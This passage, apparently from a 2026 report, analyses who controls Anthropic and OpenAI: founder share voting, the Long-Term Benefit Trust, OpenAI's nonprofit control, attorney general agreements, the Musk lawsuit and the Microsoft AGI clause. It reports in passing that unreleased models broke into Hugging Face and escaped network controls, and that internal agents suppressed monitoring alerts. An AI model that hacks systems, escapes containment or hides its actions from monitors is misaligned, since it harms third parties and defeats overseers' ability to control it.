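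The founders' Class F share carries just over half of the total vote, however many other voting shares exist. If the other shareholders have 1,000 votes, it carries about 1,004, and if Anthropic then issues another 1,000 voting shares, it carries about 2,008. According to Libnanews, the founders keep this weight even if their financial stake shrinks. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, so all seven together have a little over 61%.

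The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four can direct it on ordinary matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions require more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left, the other six split evenly, and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes also split 60% to 40% and the proposal passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide the outcome, but only when the founders are deadlocked.

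Anthropic added the founders' share late. It published seven drafts of its prospectus, and Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no such share in the first, which left control with the trust. Anyone who bought stock at the listing could read about the final arrangement beforehand, but people who had had confidence in Anthropic since 2023 because its trust was independent had less warning.

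### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would have to do this by changing the trust's powers, because the Class F share carries no votes for the directors that the trust elects.

By default, Delaware law makes it difficult to remove the trust's powers without its consent. The board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, holders of that class also vote separately. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could veto the loss of its powers. Overriding that veto would require an exception that Anthropic had written in advance, as it did with the 2023 failsafe.

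KSL reports that, to "preserve long-term flexibility", Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Class T stock might disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to the company's mission. If it passed to such a holder, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Class E shares give employees votes but no money, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that these votes concern "specified protections". Anthropic would have little reason to create such a class unless it wanted to require staff consent for certain changes that the founders should not make alone, and changes to the trust's powers are an obvious candidate.

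Mowshowitz is therefore probably right that founders and employees could change the trust's powers, but this would be much slower than overruling a decision. If the trust's directors refused to approve a release, the founders could not call a staff vote to reverse the refusal. They would have to reduce the trust's powers and then replace its directors. A listed company must also tell shareholders in advance what it is asking them to approve, so the dispute would become public before it was over.

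It is unclear whether employees would agree. Schelling's large crowd of counterparties was hard to gather, but Anthropic can reach all its employees with one email. Many of them own its stock, so they would hardly be neutral. OpenAI's staff, who also held valuable equity, helped bring Altman back within days of his firing. Some Anthropic employees joined because of its safety promises and might vote to keep the trust. Employees would be a more serious obstacle than a lender who could be paid to agree.

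### What ends the founders' share

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking back the share for no payment. The share can also end in other ways, for example if the founders dissolve the company that holds it.

Popular AI says that a majority of the continuing founders directs the vote. If so, fewer people are needed as founders leave. A majority of seven founders is four, but if only three remained, two could direct the vote, and the share would still carry 50.1%.

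Once the share is gone, the trust will keep its own rights, and Class A holders will decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust does not elect. The board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it hard for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. However, the founders are not old, and the decisions that Anthropic considers most dangerous may come long before they leave.

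### The fewest people who could make each change

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can actually say no when Anthropic's mission and commercial interests conflict. The table gives the smallest number of people who could make each change if they all agreed. It assumes that all seven board seats are filled, everyone votes, and the five trustees decide by majority. Anyone with two roles is counted once.

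| Change | Who has to agree | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the safety policy | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; a majority of the board approves | Five: four directors, including the CEO, and the officer |
| Replace one of the three directors whom shareholders elect | The founders, through Class F | Four founders |
| Replace one of the three directors whom the trust elects alone | The trust | Three trustees |
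| Replace the seventh director | The trust and the nominating committee | Three trustees and a majority of the committee |
| Amend an ordinary clause of the charter | The board proposes; a majority of general votes approves | Six: four founders, two of them directors, and two other directors |
| Reduce the trust's powers against its will | On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees; the board would normally have to propose it | At least six, and enough employees to carry the Class E vote |

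Amending the safety policy requires fewer people than amending an ordinary charter clause, and no one outside the company's leadership has to vote on it. The trust's rights under the policy do not prevent the board from amending it, and the board can amend those rights too.

The founders still cannot make an amendment alone. Of the seven founders, only Dario and Daniela Amodei are directors. Even with the third director whom shareholders elect, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, they need one more vote, either from one of the trust's three directors or from a seventh director whom the trust has nominated. The trust could therefore prevent an amendment if it chose directors who would oppose it and they all voted together.

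The trust has limited means of controlling the directors it elects. Popular AI notes that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Gadinis adds that trustees who disagree with their directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. They would also need to know about an amendment early, because replacing two directors takes longer than approving an amendment.

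### Protection from investors, and the founders' own incentives

In June 2026, before the founders' share was public knowledge, Gioino (2026) raised the concern in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that public investors could undo Anthropic's commitments. The final structure largely addresses this concern. Investors, including activists who buy up shares to replace management, cannot win a general vote against united founders, and they have no say over the trust's directors. Amazon and Google have large holdings that carry no votes.

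Anthropic warns buyers in the prospectus that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote", and that the structure may discourage takeovers. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* also reports a warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. The company may also delay or abandon business opportunities for its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In a draft quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic conceded that some decisions might conflict even with its long-term financial interests.

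Because of these warnings, a shareholder who complains about a costly delay will have trouble claiming to have been misled, so the directors can order one with less fear of a lawsuit. But a warning that Anthropic may put safety first does not oblige it to do so. Mowshowitz thinks that, in the prospectus, the company plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

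The structure protects much less against pressure from inside the company. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nine months before it had any public shareholders, under pressures that the founders feel directly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Founders who believe this have a strong reason to keep developing AI, however few votes public shareholders have.

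They also have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares after the listing, so each dollar off the share price costs him about $237m on paper. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If he does, a dollar's fall will cost him personally about $47m, which still leaves him with a large financial interest. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

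The founders' pledge does not affect their control. The Class F share has no financial value to give away, and its voting weight does not depend on how many other shares the founders own. Amodei also holds irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds.

I would not conclude from this that the founders are the wrong people to hold the power.

They have thought about these risks longer than most shareholders have, and an investor with the same votes would probably push harder for an early release. The weakness is that the people who would have to keep an expensive promise also have most of the power to change it, and the trust can stop them only through directors it has often been slow to appoint.

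Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because a public company faces constant questions and has reasons to answer them. Investors will learn more about Anthropic's finances and risks. They will also get notice of any charter change that needs a shareholder vote, but an amendment to the safety policy requires neither a vote nor notice.

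## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has promised to notify public officials before it changes certain parts of its governance. It began as a charity, and in the United States a state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, supervises charities on the public's behalf. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. California's attorney general has since sued the company.

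### A charity in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property to the subsidiary, according to a January 2026 court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and staff could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit had a claim on profits above it.

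OpenAI set the cap high, at "north of $250 billion", and the charity would get its share only after that. The cap could also rise. When Microsoft invested $10bn in 2023, it gained the right to as much as $60bn in return, and that limit was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would take it past $300bn in January 2033. The limit would have reduced Microsoft's return only if OpenAI's profits had exceeded it.

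In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By contrast, an escape clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival is careless.

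But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful and how close it is to building AGI, and the Charter leaves the details to be settled case by case. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated purpose, has at times had the strongest public model, and the two companies have kept competing.

### The dismissal of November 2023

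On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Four of the six directors made the decision, and the other two were Altman and Brockman. The four had the right to do this. They owed their duty to the charity's mission, and no investor could outvote them. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November.

The staff made the most serious threat. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Many also stood to lose money, because the crisis had put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86bn. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit and said it had jobs for colleagues who followed them. It already supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology, so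 it had little need for open threats. Investors had the least leverage. Some looked into suing the directors, who had few legal duties to them, and those buying the staff shares could withdraw.

An example with invented numbers shows the board's difficulty. Suppose the directors think OpenAI is worth 100 to the mission under a chief executive they trust, 60 under one they don't, and 10 if the staff leave. Dismissing a chief executive they don't trust is then worthwhile only if the staff are more than about 56% likely to stay. The directors may have believed on Friday that the staff were that likely to stay, but they could not have believed it once the letter appeared on Monday.

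According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That is a coherent position for a charity, and it would be hard to pressure a board known to hold it sincerely. But the board's legal power covered only the company, and most of what mattered in the company could leave within a week. If the board had destroyed it, the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, where the charity controlled nothing.

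The episode is weaker evidence about whether a promise to stop a dangerous model would hold. According to OpenAI's summary of a 2024 review, the law firm it hired concluded that the chief executive's dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. Staff would also find it much easier to accept a decision to hold back one release. An engineer who would resign over the firing of a popular chief executive might well tolerate a model arriving three months late. A veto over a single release is easier to use than the power to dismiss, because it doesn't threaten the company's survival.

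Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board as part of the settlement. The campaign group Public Citizen later argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least that month, whatever the charity's formal position.

### The first plan and the second

The idea of ending the charity's control predated the dismissal. The court order on FindLaw shows that Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, and that one aim of the plans was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

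In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The charity would hold shares in the corporation and run programmes in fields such as health and education. Investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported in January 2025 that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the charity. In April a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to intervene.

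On 5 May OpenAI said that the charity would keep control after all. But ten days later it told Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI also said it decided after talking to both offices, and it is hard to see why else it would have abandoned a plan its investors wanted. Both attorneys general could sue to stop a misuse of charitable assets, and a lawsuit would have delayed the whole transaction. This is one of the clearer cases of outsiders changing a developer's mind when the developer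 had something to lose by changing course.

OpenAI completed the second plan on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and Microsoft got 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The plan removed the profit caps, as the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that day in Obsolete, so investors got the unlimited returns they had wanted. The two attorneys general preserved the charity's control of the company.

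### What OpenAI promised the officials

The California Department of Justice set out its terms in its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page contract with OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware issued a statement of no objection with largely the same conditions. Four of the terms concern safety.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of stock, Class N, so its control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself, or to create other shares that can vote for directors (with an exception for acquisitions).

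On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the rule for Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two. If OpenAI's board held back a model for safety reasons, a shareholder would have little basis to complain that the board gave too little weight to lost sales.

The rule is less effective at forcing a delay. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's, and a director could sincerely believe that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Somebody also has to decide which questions count as safety questions, and a launch date is usually also a commercial matter.

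The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides, so this committee is the main body that could overrule him. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

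The text mentions halting releases but not halting training. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the one that escaped its network controls in September, were all unreleased at the time. The committee's approval right may well be broad enough to stop a training run, since its remit includes model development. There is no public sign that the committee ordered any of OpenAI's pauses that year, or that it has ever stopped a release.

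OpenAI must also give both attorneys general advance notice of certain changes. California gets at least 21 days' written notice of the most important ones. The period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the notice at the Foundation's expense. Delaware is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but its announcement does not give a number of days.

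Under Delaware's conditions, the company uses the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. California's memorandum describes the Charter in the same way but requires the company only to publish it. Neither state singled out the Charter's promise to assist a safer rival, and California does not list Charter amendments among the changes that require notice.

### Notice without a veto

The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The arrangements it describes are less permanent, because several of its terms anticipate that OpenAI will change those arrangements.

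| Commitment in California's memorandum | How it could change | What the attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | The Foundation consents to a charter amendment, or gives up its Class N stock | 21 days' notice of an amendment or a change of control |
| Company has the same mission as the Foundation | The Foundation consents | 21 days' notice |
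| Directors consider only the mission on safety | An amendment to the company's charter | No notice clause specific to this rule |
| Safety committee can halt releases | The Foundation's board changes the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no set period |
| Headquarters stay in California | The Foundation consents | 21 days' notice |
| The memorandum itself | Both parties agree in writing | A veto |

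The first row concerns the Foundation's control, which lasts "so long as" it holds its Class N stock. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up, and doing so would not obviously breach the memorandum. The attorney general must be told in advance and would have three weeks to persuade a judge that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose, but he has no right to withhold consent. His right to sue comes from California's charity law, so he would have it without the memorandum. The memorandum adds early warning, which matters a great deal because courts are more willing to stop a transaction than to reverse it.

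The third row may be a gap in the drafting. The memorandum states that the company's charter contains the mission-only rule, but it doesn't explicitly say that the rule will remain. An attorney general would surely argue that deleting the rule breaks the agreement, and OpenAI could answer that the statement was true when the company made it. The memorandum is explicit that the safety committee "will continue to have" its authority.

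Only the Foundation and California's attorney general are parties to the memorandum, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum gives OpenAI's staff, its users and the public no right to sue, and it sets no penalty for a breach. Delaware's attorney general, whom only that state's voters elect, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

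### One board agreeing with itself

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board. So when the memorandum requires the company to get the Foundation's approval, most of the people who decide are also directors of the company. The review calls this a structural conflict of interest.

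California gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation. About six weeks before the deadline, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The review calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be true, but Christiano and Kolter both know the technical subject well, unlike most directors. They can ask awkward questions, but they will lose any vote in which the other nine directors all oppose them.

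The overlap is less harmful on safety questions than on others, at least on paper, because directors must serve the mission on both boards when they decide safety questions. The memorandum also requires annual training to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission. The company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide the training.

When the deal came out, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a harsher criticism, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert control in November 2023, but most of the directors who tried lost their seats, and their successors know that.

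### Whether a donor can enforce a founding promise

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise himself by suing in August 2024. He had given about $38m between 2016 and 2020, and he argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. When he sued, he also owned a competitor, xAI. He wanted up to $150bn paid to charity, the for-profit structure unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed.

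The first issue was whether Musk could sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed people with a special interest in a trust, such as its trustees, to sue as well. In 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship that the university had not properly filled. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers followed these decisions in January 2026 and held that Musk had standing as a donor, even though much of his money had passed through intermediary funds. His status as a former director would not have given him standing on its own.

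Musk's standing to sue did not settle whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. The judge left the dispute over Musk's gifts for the trial, where OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that his money had come without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The judge also left for trial evidence from 2017 about OpenAI's commitment to the nonprofit structure. In September of that year, Altman had told Musk he remained enthusiastic about the structure. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie".

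On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk had three years to bring the trust claim from the time he knew, or should have known, of the breach, so the claim was timely only if that was in August 2021 or later. According to Daily Journal, Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, while OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit company in 2019. Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft, for helping OpenAI commit the alleged breach, also failed.

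The time limit for suing is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a promise that is abandoned gradually. OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019, licensed a model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, took far more money in 2023 and removed the caps in 2025. A lawsuit at the first step would have looked like an overreaction, because the charity was still in control and investors' returns were still capped. But by the time the change is unmistakable, the time limit may have been running for years.

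As The Next Web wrote, the verdict did not settle whether donors can challenge such conversions, but the trial judge had already answered part of that question in January. Her ruling may encourage other donors, although it does not bind other courts. It would help very few people, because the employees, legislators and members of the public who relied on OpenAI's founding promise gave no money on stated conditions.

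A private enforcer such as Musk can also settle. The remaining claims, mostly about competition law, went to confidential mediation in July, and the mediation can cover any claim without a final judgment, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis from the autumn. The court had not yet entered a separate final judgment on the trust claim, and Musk had not filed an appeal. He could therefore give up his chance to revive the founding promise in exchange for something useful to xAI, much as the lender in the earlier example sold its waiver, but his choice would not bind the attorneys general.

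### California goes to court

Critics of the 2025 agreements doubted that the attorneys general would ever use their powers. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported that experts thought the company could end up directing the charity in many ways. The campaign Not For Private Gain listed five indicators for judging OpenAI's conduct over the following year. It also quoted Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, who said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

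In August 2026 Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. On 16 November he sued. He accuses the company of stonewalling his investigations, CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had already agreed to give him quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about its operations. If his accusation is true, those terms did not get him the information he needed for his investigations.

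The lawsuit asks a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Bonta argues that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

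These claims rest on general laws about nuisance and unfair business practices, so Bonta could have brought them against a developer that had never been a charity and had signed no agreement. The suit is good evidence that an elected official will take on OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the memorandum. It does show that signing the memorandum did not protect OpenAI from being sued by Bonta, who had reserved all his other rights. There is no public sign that Delaware has sued OpenAI over the conditions Delaware set.

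Bonta also used OpenAI's disclosures against it. He cited the company's October report that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. For the public, this is how a promise of transparency ought to work, but it also gives the company a reason to publish less.

### How far to rely on an elected official

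The argument for the agreements is that two officials outside OpenAI, the attorneys general, can now learn of certain changes in advance and challenge them in court. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent arrangement. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, praised Delaware's agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete. OpenAI cannot appoint an attorney general or lawfully pay one to ignore a change, so in both respects an attorney general is more like the trustee in the earlier example than the lender.

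But an attorney general also has other concerns. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state had attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A company that important to the state's finances has bargaining power. To his credit, Bonta sued anyway, but only after a break-in that had been in the news for months. A quiet amendment to the safety committee's powers would put much less pressure on him to act.

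Nobody can make either attorney general act, because each chooses which cases to bring. Both are also elected, so a successor may have different priorities. A future attorney general of California could agree in writing to end the memorandum, or could let the 21 days run out, which would be easier and attract less notice.

The attorneys general also have less bargaining power than they did in 2025, when OpenAI needed their approval to finish its restructuring and they could extract concessions by withholding it. Undoing the restructuring now would disrupt the shareholdings of Microsoft, OpenAI's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, at a company that was preparing in May 2026 to go public at a valuation of close to $1 trillion. A judge would hesitate to order that, just as the directors hesitated in November 2023 once they saw the consequences of dismissing Sam Altman. The orders that California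 Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking are narrower, and a court could impose them without undoing the restructuring. If he wins them, OpenAI will need a judge's approval to change them, which it does not need to change anything in its safety policy.

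## OpenAI's contracts with investors and with Microsoft

Investors who supply billions of dollars can ask for promises in return, and unlike most of the public, they can usually sue if the developer breaks them. OpenAI's first investors accepted terms that put its mission ahead of their returns. Five years later, new investors put in money on the condition that OpenAI change the structure those terms had protected.

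### Investing in the spirit of a donation

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI put such terms in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork (OpenAI, 2019). The for-profit's operating agreement also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*).

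OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on questions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. In line with the Charter's promise to assist a like-minded rival, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with one even if its investors got nothing.

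These terms restrained the investors more than they restrained OpenAI. An investor who had signed them could hardly have complained about lost profits if the board had held back a model for a year. But investors would have had little reason to object if the board had rushed the same model out, and the public had no contract to enforce. The caps removed investors' interest in profits above a certain level, but that level was too high to make them any more patient about the next release. The nonprofit could also agree to remove the caps, as it did in 2025.

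### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI told the investors that within two years it would become a more conventional company, in which the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and no longer have control.

Press accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI missed the deadline. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6bn with 9% interest. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the investment would convert to debt. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, some investors could renegotiate or take back their money. These accounts are compatible, since a lender can collect a debt or renegotiate it.

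If the interest was annual, OpenAI would have owed about $7.8bn in October 2026. In 2024 it expected to lose about $5bn on revenue of $3.7bn. It could therefore have repaid the $7.8bn only with money from new investors, who would probably have wanted the same restructuring.

On 31 March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a funding round for OpenAI of up to $40bn, with $30bn of its own money and $10bn from others. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December, SoftBank could cut its share to $20bn, and OpenAI could look for other investors to replace that money, Fortune (2025) reported. The other investors' $10bn would not change, according to NBC Philadelphia. SoftBank paid $7.5bn in April, so a missed deadline could have reduced its remaining payment from $22.5bn to $12.5bn.

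OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline and a year before the earlier investors' deadline. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5bn on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

The investors did not get everything OpenAI had described to them in 2024, because the two attorneys general had kept the charity in control. No investor is publicly known to have asked for its money back. The investors had received shares without profit caps, and demanding repayment would have meant giving up a stake worth several times what they had paid. An investor's right to withdraw its money is therefore only a moderately strong threat. It pushed OpenAI to restructure, but not on the terms OpenAI had first described.

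A delay past the end of the year could have cost OpenAI $10bn, so the deadlines probably also gave the attorneys general more leverage, although nobody designed them to do that.

### What a declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1bn. Their contract, made public as an exhibit at the Musk trial, used the Charter's definition of AGI, as TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI described this on the website as leaving AGI to "the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

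The clause had strengths as a safety measure. It let the board withhold OpenAI's most powerful system from the company's biggest investor without breaching the contract, paying compensation or asking permission. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. The executives did not expect OpenAI to use the clause.

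But the clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI. A declaration would have freed the company from sharing its best technology with Microsoft, whether or not it made anybody safer. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that he saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide such a question. But he foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's.

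The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly made it much harder to declare AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report based on documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100bn. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work.

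The profit figure meant that the board could cut off Microsoft's access only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft roughly the return it hoped for. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92bn on the roughly $13bn it had invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider reports that the target, like the cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment, was to grow by 20% a year from 2025.

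The $100bn requirement is a sensible protection for an investor, but it has little to do with danger. A model could be capable enough that a careful board would want to restrict it years before anyone could show that it would earn that much. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Because the requirement covered what the systems were able to earn rather than what they had earned, the board could have argued from a forecast, but Microsoft would have had a strong basis for disputing it.

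In October 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, and the companies signed a new agreement. It added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI did not announce who would choose the panel or what test it would apply (OpenAI, 2025). The panel could block a declaration but could not make one. Its review would have protected Microsoft from an opportunistic declaration, but would also have let outsiders overrule a sincere one.

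The new agreement also made a finding of AGI much less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. The board had given up most of its power to keep an AGI system away from Microsoft.

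Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of its cloud services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. This may be the closest the published terms come to a contractual limit on building powerful AI. It restrained Microsoft rather than OpenAI, and the limits were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

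On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They removed the AGI clause two months later. Microsoft had been considering legal action over OpenAI's deal with Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), and both sides wanted to settle what OpenAI could sell through other cloud companies.

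Under the amendment, OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its product revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft (2026) announced that these payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", so a declaration of AGI would no longer stop them. A person familiar with the company's position told The Irish Times that Microsoft "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

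| Agreement | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft would then have lost | What the companies traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Any right to the AGI system | Microsoft invested $1bn and became OpenAI's preferred commercial partner |
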